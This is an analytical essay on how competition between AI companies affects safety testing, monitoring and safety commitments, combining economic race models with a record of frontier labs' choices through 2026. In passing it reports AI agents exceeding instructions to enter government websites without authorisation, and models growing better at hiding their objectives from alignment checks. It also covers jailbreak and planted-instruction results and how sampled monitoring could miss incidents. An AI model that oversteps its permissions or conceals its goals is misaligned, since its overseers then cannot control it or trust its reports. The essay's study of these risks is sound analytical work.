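Gan's model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company uses a fixed 5 per cent of its computing for safety research, decides what share to use for making its AI more capable, and serves customers with the rest. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower company knows more about safety when it reaches each new level of capability. It also stays longer at each dangerous level, which can cancel the benefit, but with Gan's numbers going slower is safer on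 balance.

A company's expected payoff is

U = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

The first factor is the chance that no catastrophe occurs, where H is the total danger across all companies over the whole period. The second discounts money that arrives later, where T is the number of months until the company finishes and r is the monthly discount rate. In the brackets, Π is the prize for commercial leadership, p is the chance of winning it, and B is what the company earns without it.

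The chance of winning depends on when each company finishes:

pₙ = e^(−κTₙ) / Σe^(−κTₘ)

where the sum runs over all the companies. If κ is zero, the prize is a lottery. Gan uses κ = 0.075, so that a company a year ahead of two level rivals wins with a probability of 55 per cent instead of a third.

Consider a company deciding whether to take one more month. Let V be the amount by which that month lowers H if the whole industry waits. A common rule for all companies would accept the month whenever V is at least r, because nobody gains on anyone else and the only cost is the later payoff. A company deciding alone reduces only its own share of the danger, 1/N of the total among N companies, so it waits only if V is at least Nr. If waiting also worsens its chance of winning, V has to reach

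Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The table gives the results for three companies, with r = 0.25 per cent and π = 0.5.

| Who decides, and what speed earns | Fall in H needed to accept one more month | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common rule for all companies | 0.25 points | 69 months | 6% |
| Each company alone, prize decided by lottery | 0.75 points | 55 months | 12% |
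| Each company alone, racing for the prize | 8.3 points | 18 months | 75% |

Most of the difference disappears when the prize no longer rewards speed, but this overstates the prize's role because the two reasons amplify each other. A company that ignores two-thirds of the danger also has less reason to hold back from chasing the prize. If each company had to count all the danger it created but could still race for the prize, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 33 per cent. Gan attributes 65 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule to the prize, after averaging the results of removing the two reasons in either order.

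Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, so neither is a finding. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing on capability research, and chose κ to produce that share. The model therefore shows how strongly the prize must reward speed for such a race to make sense. The 69 months are a result of the model, but an extreme one, because companies under the common rule spend only 0.06 per cent of their computing on capability research, which is close to stopping it.

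The prize accounts for less of the gap when catastrophe is less likely. If racing carries a 25 per cent risk, the common rule reduces it to 4 per cent, and the prize accounts on average for 44 per cent of the gap, less than the ignored danger does. Below about 12 per cent, the calculation no longer works, because companies would spend more than half their computing on research even if speed earned no prize. Waiting would prevent too little danger to be worth it to them. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the probability are 5 to 10 per cent. Gan argues that his figure should be higher because it assumes a takeoff at full speed, but how much higher is a matter of judgement.

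In one check, he raised every company's safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of computing, and the probability of catastrophe fell from 75 to 54 per cent. The companies used part of the safety benefit to go faster, raising their capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, because greater safety made speed less dangerous.

### When rivals can slow down together

Companies in Gan's model choose their pace once, but real companies can watch each other and react, which can let them cooperate without a rule. Fudenberg and Koh study two companies that can change their speed at any moment, from 0 (a full stop) to 1. Safety knowledge advances on its own at a constant speed g, which is below 1. When the leading company's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle, a disaster becomes possible, and it grows more likely as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

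Before a disaster, a company's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's. Two patterns of behaviour matter most. In one, both companies race at full speed forever. In the other, called pacing, once the companies are level with each other and with safety, they advance only as fast as safety does. A leader may pause until its rival catches up, and then both pace.

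Which pattern can last depends on the danger of racing, λ, measured as an equivalent constant rate of disaster.

| Danger of racing | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

A racing company gains capability faster than a pacing one by 1 − g. If both race, each gains α from its own progress and loses β from its rival's, so racing together benefits both when the danger is below the first limit. A company that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up the full α and still loses β, so it will slow down alone only when the danger is above the second limit.

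When the danger is between the two limits, companies can get stuck in a race that neither wants. In one of the paper's examples, with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, the limits are 0.5 and 1 and the danger is 0.9. For two companies that start level with safety, pacing forever is worth 0.40 per unit of starting profit, while racing forever is worth 0.34. But if a company with a small lead slows down for a while and its rival never does, it gets slightly less than it would by racing at once, so whether the companies race or pace depends on what each expects the other to do.

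This contradicts a bleaker result in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which describes a "suicide region" where companies invest and release as fast as they can although they expect to lose money, and concludes that even an existential catastrophe would not restrain them. The companies in Bueno de Mesquita's model are in a similar position. The disagreement depends largely on whether a company's restraint can change what its rival does. A greater danger gives the company little reason to hold back if the rival will build the dangerous system anyway, but it makes restraint more attractive to both if the rival is waiting to see whether the company holds back.

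Restraint also requires each company to see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between when a company builds a model internally and when it releases it, which lets the company race in secret and build a lead before its rival notices. When the danger is moderate, pacing fails if the delay is too long, but when the danger is above the second limit, pacing can last however long the delay is.

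Secrecy makes this race more dangerous, whereas in Armstrong's model the danger increases when teams know about each other's progress. Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety only once, so learning that a rival is close can only push them to choose less. Companies that can respond to each other over months can use the same knowledge to check that a rival is keeping an unspoken agreement.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster destroys both companies, so self-interest can hold them back. An accident that mainly harms outsiders would give them much less reason to slow down. The companies in their model also don't choose how much to spend on safety, since safety knowledge advances at the same speed whatever they do. As in Gan's model, racing reduces the time available for safety research but not its funding.

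### What a month of testing has to prevent

The invented company from the earlier calculations shows what this means for a single decision. A month of testing before a release costs it $20 million in bills and $200 million in lost profit from the delay. If F is the testing bill, v the profit lost per month, T the number of months and q the amount by which testing lowers the chance of an accident, testing pays when the company's own loss from an accident, L, satisfies

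L > (F + vT)/q

If the month of testing lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point, the testing is worth its cost only if the loss would exceed $22 billion ($220 million divided by 0.01). Without the cost of delay, the threshold would be $2 billion.

A company worth less than $22 billion can't lose enough to make the test worthwhile to its shareholders, even if an accident would do $1 trillion of damage to other people.

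A company can test for less than a full month. Testing usually finds the most obvious problems in the first week, and it finds fewer in each later week. The next table therefore assigns more of the one percentage point to the earlier weeks. Each week costs $5 million in bills and $50 million in delay.

| Week of testing | Fall in the chance of an accident | Own loss needed, with the cost of delay | Own loss needed, without it |
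|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 points | $11 billion | $1 billion |
| Second | 0.25 points | $22 billion | $2 billion |
| Third | 0.15 points | $37 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Fourth | 0.10 points | $55 billion | $5 billion |

A company that would lose $30 billion in an accident tests its model for two weeks before releasing it, but would test for the full four weeks if delay had no cost. In a race, it still runs the cheap and obvious checks but skips the later weeks, when testers could design experiments for the particular model and repeat the ones that failed.

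Making the tests cheaper hardly helps. Even if they were free, a full month's delay would still require a loss of $20 billion. Running the tests during training, so that they delay the release by only one week, would reduce the required loss to $7 billion.

### An experiment on falling behind

These models assume that people in a race calculate their responses to incentives. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually behave. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of 338. Each played a company in a race against one other participant.

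In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved a player one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately. For example, when the opponent played Safe, Unsafe paid 2.4 units of experimental money and Safe paid 1. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of ending it. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, or the players split the prize if they tied.

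A winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability depended on how often they had played it, with a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent for someone who did so in every round, depending on the version of the experiment. The three versions had 97, 105 and 136 participants respectively.

The researchers preregistered two predictions, and the data supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but the two groups behaved almost identically, differing by 0.03 standard deviations (Cohen's d). They also expected a separate test of people's taste for risk to predict how often they played Unsafe, but it did not.

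Participants in the version with a 10 per cent maximum played Unsafe more often than those in the other versions, by 0.34 standard deviations compared with the 60 per cent version and 0.32 compared with the 90 per cent version. The researchers added the 10 per cent version after seeing the first results, so its participants also took part later than the others.

The finding in the title comes from an unplanned analysis. A player who had just played Safe had nearly twice the odds of switching to Unsafe if the opponent had just played Unsafe. After a round in which both had played Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of playing Unsafe by about 26 per cent, so players who were behind took more risks.

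The result on race position is the weaker of the two. It was barely significant (p = 0.048), and was no longer significant when the researchers excluded each player's first choice (p = 0.11). In a simpler version that assumed position has the same effect after every kind of round, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to play Unsafe, but this could also have been chance. The effect of the opponent's last move was positive in every version, although it narrowly missed significance in the type of analysis the researchers had preregistered (p = 0.057).

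The experiment can't show that competition itself makes people less careful, because every participant had a rival. Unsafe play also paid more in each round, so some participants may have chosen it for the money rather than to win. A setback hurt only the player who caused it, whereas much of the harm from AI would fall on others. Still, the experiment suggests that people may react more to what a rival has just done than to how large the risk is. A company might likewise shorten a test because a rival released early, even if a careful estimate of the danger would not lead it to do so.

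### Whether safety work slows a company down

All these models assume that safety work slows developers down, but much real safety work does not fit that assumption. Training a model to follow instructions reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring AI companies, argues that safety spending is hard to separate from spending on product quality, and that fierce competition should therefore encourage a good deal of safety spending.

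Better safety can also make progress more valuable. Emery and colleagues describe work by Stafford and others in which safety and research complement each other, so more of one raises the return on the other. Engineers work faster with a model they can trust to run unsupervised, and a company with good safeguards can sell abilities it would otherwise have to withhold.

Suppose the invented company's month of testing also uncovers faults that would have reduced the new model's profit by 5 per cent for three months. Fixing them is worth $30 million, which lowers the accident loss needed to justify testing from $22 billion to $19 billion. If the faults would have halved profit, fixing them would be worth $300 million, and the test would pay for itself even if it prevented no accident.

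But this works only for faults that customers would notice, so it doesn't extend to tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The insurance paper similarly argues that competition encourages companies to prevent many kinds of accident while they neglect rare catastrophes, and it cites reports of leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous abilities.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci show in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can even lead a company to hold back its AI, so that a rival takes the risk of going first and the company can learn from what happens. In their model, companies release too early when being first brings a large advantage, and they are more likely to do so when their technologies are similar enough to share the same weaknesses. Waiting is much more attractive when the second company to release can still profit, as it often can with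 ordinary software, than in a race whose winner expects to keep the lead.

The effect of a race on safety work also depends on when the work has to happen. The pressure is greatest on work that can start only once the model is finished and must end before release, such as a trial with human volunteers or an outside group's test of the final version. Many evaluations can run during training, and a company can improve a monitoring filter after release, as Anthropic did with the crude biology filter on Claude Fable 5.

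### How much caution a lead can buy

A company that is far enough ahead should be able to do safety work without losing its lead. In Armstrong's formula, the leader's safety rises in proportion to its lead until the lead equals the enmity between teams, at which point the leader is completely safe. The average lead shrinks as teams join, from a third of μ, the maximum capability, with two teams to a sixth with five.

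The invented company's new model earns an extra $200 million a month until a rival matches it. Suppose a rival working independently will have an equally good model in three months, whatever the company does. Each month the company delays release for testing then shortens its three-month lead by a month and costs it $200 million.

Now suppose that no rival is close, and others can catch up only by studying the model for three months after its release. The company gets its three profitable months whenever it releases. A month of testing postpones $600 million of profit, which costs $5 million at an interest rate of 10 per cent a year. Adding the $20 million testing bill brings the total to $25 million. Testing is then worth the money if an accident would cost the company more than $2.5 billion, compared with $22 billion when a rival is close.

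In 2026 the leading US companies were usually within a few months of one another, closer to the first case. Anthropic still delayed its next training run, so a company with close rivals can decide to wait.

A leader far ahead of its rivals does not always use its lead for safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader pauses when safety knowledge is close behind its capability, but keeps racing when safety knowledge is too far behind, because a pause long enough to remove the danger would sacrifice too much growth. If a leader uses its newest model to build the next one, v stays high even when no rival is near.

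## What AI companies have cut and what they have kept

Under the race model, companies in a hurry should shorten their tests and publish safety reports late, and the record from 2023 to 2026 fits that prediction fairly well. The record offers little support for the price model's prediction that price competition should reduce monitoring and leave cheap models with the least protection, but outsiders can detect late reports far more easily than missing filters.

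### OpenAI's shorter tests

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023, but by April 2025 sometimes had less than a week. The word "reckless" in the title came from a current tester.

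A race explains the shorter testing better than a price war does, because shorter testing saves some money but mostly saves time. The invented company loses $200 million of profit for each month it waits, so six months of testing would cost it $1.2 billion in lost profit, and one week would cost it less than $50 million. City AM and Investing.com both linked the change to OpenAI's competition with other developers, and City AM named Google, Meta and xAI.

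There are more innocent explanations. Programs had taken over some of the work that people did for GPT-4. OpenAI published a new version of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in the same month. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes the approach as automated tests plus in-depth reviews. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to that policy when the newsletter Obsolete asked about the *Financial Times* story. GPT-4 was also a large step up from earlier models, and a modest upgrade may need less study. But automation doesn't explain why testers found the work less thorough, and one person who had tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

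The claim that testing time was shortened is credible because eight sources support it. The evidence about motive is weaker because testers know how many days they had but don't always know why an executive chose the release date.

In the known cases, outside testers of later models had between three working days and three weeks, still far short of six months.

### Safety reports that came late or never

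Several models went on sale in 2025 without the usual system card, which some companies call a model card.

| Model | Release | Safety report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research agent | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | – |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |

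The dates are public, so nobody disputes the gaps between model releases and safety reports, but what the gaps mean is less clear. A company may have finished its tests and still be writing them up, or it may still be testing a model that people are already using, and outsiders can't tell which. Google said Gemini 2.5 Pro was still experimental when it came out. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so needed no separate system card. xAI had not regularly published such reports.

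Google's report and OpenAI's report on its research agent were probably late because the companies were in a hurry to release. Writing a report takes a few people a few weeks, which costs very little compared with a model's revenue, so a company is unlikely to skip it to save money. Publishing the report afterwards, however, lets the company release the model on the day it prefers. GPT-4.1 is a more ambiguous case. It was cheaper than its predecessor and aimed at developers, so it also fits the prediction that cheap models get less attention, although the reason OpenAI gave concerned the model's abilities.

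By 2026 some omissions had become formal policy. Anthropic, for example, did not require uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier. Such trials are slow and need volunteers, so skipping them saves time and money. The exemption is reasonable if Anthropic's cheaper tests reliably identify which models advance the frontier.

### The pace of autumn 2026

Releases then came much faster. Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks, the last on 18 November, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI released four in the 26 days from 3 to 29 September. The European Union's code of practice treats four weeks as appropriate for most evaluations. A company that spent four weeks evaluating each model, and finished one before starting the next, would need sixteen weeks for four models.

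When companies release models in quick succession, they have to test several at once, reuse results from one model for the next, or test for less time. The first two don't necessarily reduce safety work. Testers can start on a model before its training ends, and a small model trained to imitate a larger one probably shares many of its faults. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after a week, so any pre-release evaluation of the new version that lasted more than a week must have begun before the old one went on sale. Such short gaps leave little time to test each model separately, but on their own they are weak evidence that a company skipped any tests.

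### What companies allow themselves when a rival takes more risk

Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. In these documents, companies describe how they will manage risk as their models improve. Most of these promises are voluntary. The leading companies have also written down what they may do if a rival is less careful, so the frameworks are unusually direct evidence about the race between them.

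In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements" (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*). OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The first version of the framework, from December 2023, had no such clause. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that critics objected to the change.

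The last condition matters most because two companies bound by this clause could not keep lowering their safety standards in response to each other, since each would have to stay safer than the other. A careless third company could still lead both to lower their standards to just above its own. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, so the clause may not last in this form.

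Google DeepMind took a looser position in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which set no conditions like OpenAI's. The company presented some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that they do much less good unless every capable developer adopts them. It warned that whether it adopted them itself might depend on what others did.

Anthropic has changed its position the most. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). From October 2024, the policy let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026, the company dropped the promise to pause. One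 executive told *Time* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead" (reported in Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July 2026, argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for, so it gave up the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

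What remains depends on what competitors do:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while the lead lasts |
| Every close competitor has strong safety measures | To match or exceed them | Yes |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

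The promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost or that have plausibly helped double the pace of AI progress.

The table has no row for a competitor that is close behind and careless, the situation the race model describes. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause. Its firm promises cover cases in which it would lose little by waiting, because no competitor is close or because the others are also being careful. The models of Armstrong and of Fudenberg and Koh predict restraint in much the same situations.

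This is the best evidence that the race has weakened a safety commitment, because the company itself gives that as the reason. Other considerations contributed: Anthropic found lists of required controls too rigid for future models, and a board member argued against "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Earlier changes had loosened the rules for reasons unrelated to rivals. In October 2024 Anthropic moved its full assessments from every three months to every six, because the shorter cycle led staff to run frequent tests at the expense of better ones. It also dropped a requirement to spend 1 per cent of computing on drawing out a model's abilities during tests. In May 2025, eight days before releasing the first model under its new security standard, it stopped requiring that standard to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that so few employees could steal a model that this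 barely affected the risk. The timing suggests that the release date also mattered, though only Anthropic knows how close it was to meeting the original standard.

None of these changes proves that Anthropic did less safety work. A company can still do what it no longer promises to do, and Anthropic delayed a model nine months after dropping this promise.

### The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI was the first to wait, pausing training of its most advanced models in September 2026 after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. On 28 September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing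 tasks, and OpenAI needed to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

The most likely cause of the delay is the one OpenAI gave, a fault found in testing. The company also had a reason to look careful, because it announced the delay the day before a White House meeting on AI that its president was expected to attend. The delay may have hurt OpenAI less than it seems. The next day it released GPT-6.1 Sol, which Woolf rated close to the existing Astra, so customers had something new to buy while they waited for the flagship.

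In November, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models, pushing back some launches, because its misuse classifiers (filters that block harmful requests) were not good enough for more capable models. It had limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei calling these "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment".

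Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. The company gave outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture access similar to an employee's. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable.

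Amodei says that no incident prompted the training delay and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. Other motives are plausible. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory. A new Congress would sit in January, and AI regulation was a priority for its incoming majority. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

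The staff transfers are harder to explain as publicity, because they take people away from building the next model. But in Mowshowitz's reading, the prospectus Anthropic had given investors a month earlier played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and indicated that it would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that requires a near-term sacrifice and sometimes doesn't. There is good evidence that Anthropic made some sacrifice, but much less evidence of how large it was.

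Investors didn't seem to expect the delay to set Anthropic back much in the race, since its shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption may also have raised the price.

Using the AI Futures Project's model, Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 6 per cent of its length, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the delay. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would push back full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office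 work by about four.

Lifland's group wants a much longer pause, so it has some interest in finding this one inadequate, and its model relies on uncertain guesses about how AI research will speed up. If the estimate is roughly right, the delay slows progress only slightly, but it also does little harm to the company's position. A company that loses three days of progress gives up little of its lead, even if one product comes out six weeks late. The main purpose of the delay was to give Anthropic time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that time is useful whether or not the delay postpones dangerous capabilities.

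These delays count against the simplest race model, in which a company with close rivals never waits. They fit better with the version in which companies watch each other. OpenAI had already slowed down, which made it easier for Anthropic to do the same. Amodei hopes that rivals will copy Anthropic's responsible practices when candidates who turn them down mention those practices. Mowshowitz suspects that candidates sometimes praise a responsible practice to fit in at Anthropic, so rivals may overestimate how much it matters in hiring. That would still push them towards the practice, at least until they discovered the mistake.

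### What employees fear

A few days before Anthropic's announcement, more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, writes that researchers and other staff feared executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back "even when it costs us".

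Given the number of sources, the fear is very likely widespread. But it concerns a choice that executives had not yet made, and the same article shows both companies holding back products they could have sold. A company that withholds its best model gives up revenue but can stay in the race by using the model to build the next one. Some employees therefore wanted to stop training new models, and Anthropic's spokesperson conceded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

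### Monitoring grew during the price war

OpenAI announced stronger monitoring between two price cuts, contrary to the price model's prediction that companies will economise on monitoring when prices fall. It cut the price of its small model, Luna, by 80 per cent on 30 July 2026, announced the monitoring on 18 August, and discounted a larger model, Sol, three days later. Constantin reports that the monitoring would add about 20 per cent to computing.

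OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the new monitoring: the Hugging Face incident in July, and early evidence that the company's coming flagship, Astra, might reach the most serious level of hacking ability in its framework. By September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was its first model to reach that level and that releasing it required stronger safeguards. It then extended the monitoring to Astra's use of tools for outside customers. In November, the company said that it monitored most internal and external uses of its models, including every internal use that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

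The incident is the most likely cause, since OpenAI cited it and the monitoring followed within weeks. Government pressure may also have contributed. The episode shows that a frightening event can outweigh a price war, at least for a company whose flagship model still sells at a premium. But it is a weaker test of the price model than it first appears, because the August announcement concerned model development, so much of the cost probably fell on OpenAI's own research rather than on the tokens it was selling more cheaply.

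Anthropic's pause on releases suggests the same. Pressure to cut monitoring could have led the company to launch new models with its existing filters, but it held the models back. It gave up some sales by doing so, as it had in June, when the crude filter on Claude Fable 5 blocked too much rather than too little.

These are the companies' own accounts of their monitoring. The dates and the direction of change are clear, but only OpenAI can check the 20 per cent figure.

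### Cheap and expensive models from one company

If price competition weakens protection, a company's cheaper models should have weaker protections than its expensive ones. In 2025, Anthropic sold Claude Haiku 4.5 for $1 per million input tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 for $3 and Claude Opus 4.1 for $15. Sonnet and Opus had the company's stricter protections, which include filters against weapons instructions. Haiku had a lighter set that doesn't require those filters. Haiku was also the model that declined none of the toxins in the *BioFirewall* exercise.

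This fits what the price model predicts, but Anthropic's stated reason, in its system card, was that its tests had found Haiku could give only limited help with such weapons. The prices support that explanation, because Sonnet cost a fifth as much as Opus and had the same level of protection. Opus 5.5 also got stricter safeguards along with its lower price. Under its current policy, Anthropic promises that any model that could significantly help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons will, regardless of price, have filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers.

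Capability is therefore more likely than price to determine how much protection a model gets. The evidence is only moderate, because cheap models are usually less capable, so either rule would leave Haiku with less protection. A cheap but very capable model would be a better test, and companies were selling some by late 2026. A monitor that cost 10 cents per million input tokens would cost 1 per cent of the $10 that OpenAI charges for Astra, 5 per cent of the $2 it charges for GPT-6.1 Sol, and as much as the entire price of GPT-6 Luna. A company that wanted to monitor Luna as closely as Astra would need a far cheaper monitor, or would have to check only a sample of the traffic.

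### Open-weight models on other companies' servers

The price model should apply best to hosts that run somebody else's open-weight model, because they sell the same product at prices close to cost. These hosts also tend to have weaker protections. When OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it warned in the model card that some developers would need extra safeguards to reproduce the protections built into its own service. In their 2025 *Nature* paper on the reasoning model R1, DeepSeek's researchers rated the model's own safety as moderate, and much better when combined with the risk-control system on the company's service, which other hosts don't get with the weights.

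Companies that host AI models have differed in whether they filter content by default. In 2025 Microsoft ran a content filter by default on many of the open models in its Azure service and charged for the checks separately. Together AI, a specialist host, let developers add a moderation model to their requests, but a customer looking for the lowest price could leave it out.

In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which it had run on its own computers. The evaluation gives an idea of how a model behaves without outside filters. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of phrasing requests to get past a model's training, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the US models tested. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were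 also about twelve times as likely as those built on the US models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.

These figures mostly reflect how DeepSeek trained its models. Training a model to refuse is a fixed cost that adds little to the price of a token, so price competition among hosts can't explain the gap. DeepSeek may have spent less on this training because it was racing to catch up, had less money and computing power, or cared less. The Center belongs to a government that openly wants American models to win, but its test was simple, and others could repeat it with the same weights.

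Low margins probably discourage hosts from adding their own filters, but hosts also have other reasons not to add them. Many see themselves as suppliers of computing and leave safety to the developers who build on their services. Those developers may want to choose their own filter, because a second one would refuse more legitimate requests. A filter at one host also achieves little when anyone with enough chips can run the same weights without it. The evidence that hosts offer less protection is fairly strong, but little of it shows that price is the reason, and none of it shows a host removing a filter it once had.

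### Whether outsiders could see a cut

There is no publicly known case of an AI company weakening or removing monitoring to save money. The closest is OpenAI's practice of scaling back Safety Reasoner, its content checker, once a launch is under way, which the company describes as adjusting to actual use. This saves computing power, but outsiders don't know what the reduced checks miss, so they can't tell whether it also reduces safety.

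This absence would be more reassuring if cuts were easy to notice. Outsiders can test a filter by sending it harmful requests. If the filter blocked 95 per cent of them and a cheaper version blocked 85 per cent, a tester could usually detect the difference by sending about 140 requests before the change and 140 after. But the tester would risk losing their account and might not know whether the filter or the model had refused a request.

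A company that uses a monitor to review its agents' actions afterwards could go from checking every task to checking one in five, and customers would still get the same answers at the same speed. The first public sign of the cut might be an incident that checking every task would have caught.

Even employees may not know whether their company has kept its safety commitments. "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it," a former OpenAI employee wrote to Obsolete about the company's safety procedures. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic are better placed to know, but they had only just begun in late 2026 and had no earlier level of monitoring to compare with their findings. Amodei wants the law to require such evaluators at every frontier company to verify that safety controls operate as described.

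Monitoring can also get worse without anybody cutting it. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and have become better at concealing their objectives. Its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". If a company began catching fewer problems, outsiders would have to work out whether it was spending less on monitoring, its models had become safer, or the models had learned to hide more.

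## Evidence from other industries

The AI price war is only months old, and outsiders have no figures on how much monitoring each company does. Older industries have decades of records on accidents, fires and dangerous products. Researchers can use some of those records to study price competition and races separately, because an airline can have an unprofitable year without being in a race, and a scientist can race a rival without selling anything.

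### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 to see whether they had more accidents after less profitable years. Much of an airline's safety spending, such as maintenance and crew training, recurs for as long as it flies, as monitoring does for an AI company. Rose modelled the number of accidents in a year as

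accidents = departures × e^(b × margin + other factors)

The margin is the airline's operating margin in the previous year, and b measures how strongly accidents respond to it. The previous year's margin is the better measure because an accident can reduce profit in the year it happens. The other factors include average flight length, the airline's experience and conditions that affected every airline in the same year.

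Rose estimated b at −0.97. An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) would therefore have about 7.4 per cent fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. That comparison removes lasting differences between airlines, so it is less likely that the link exists only because good managers produce both profits and safety.

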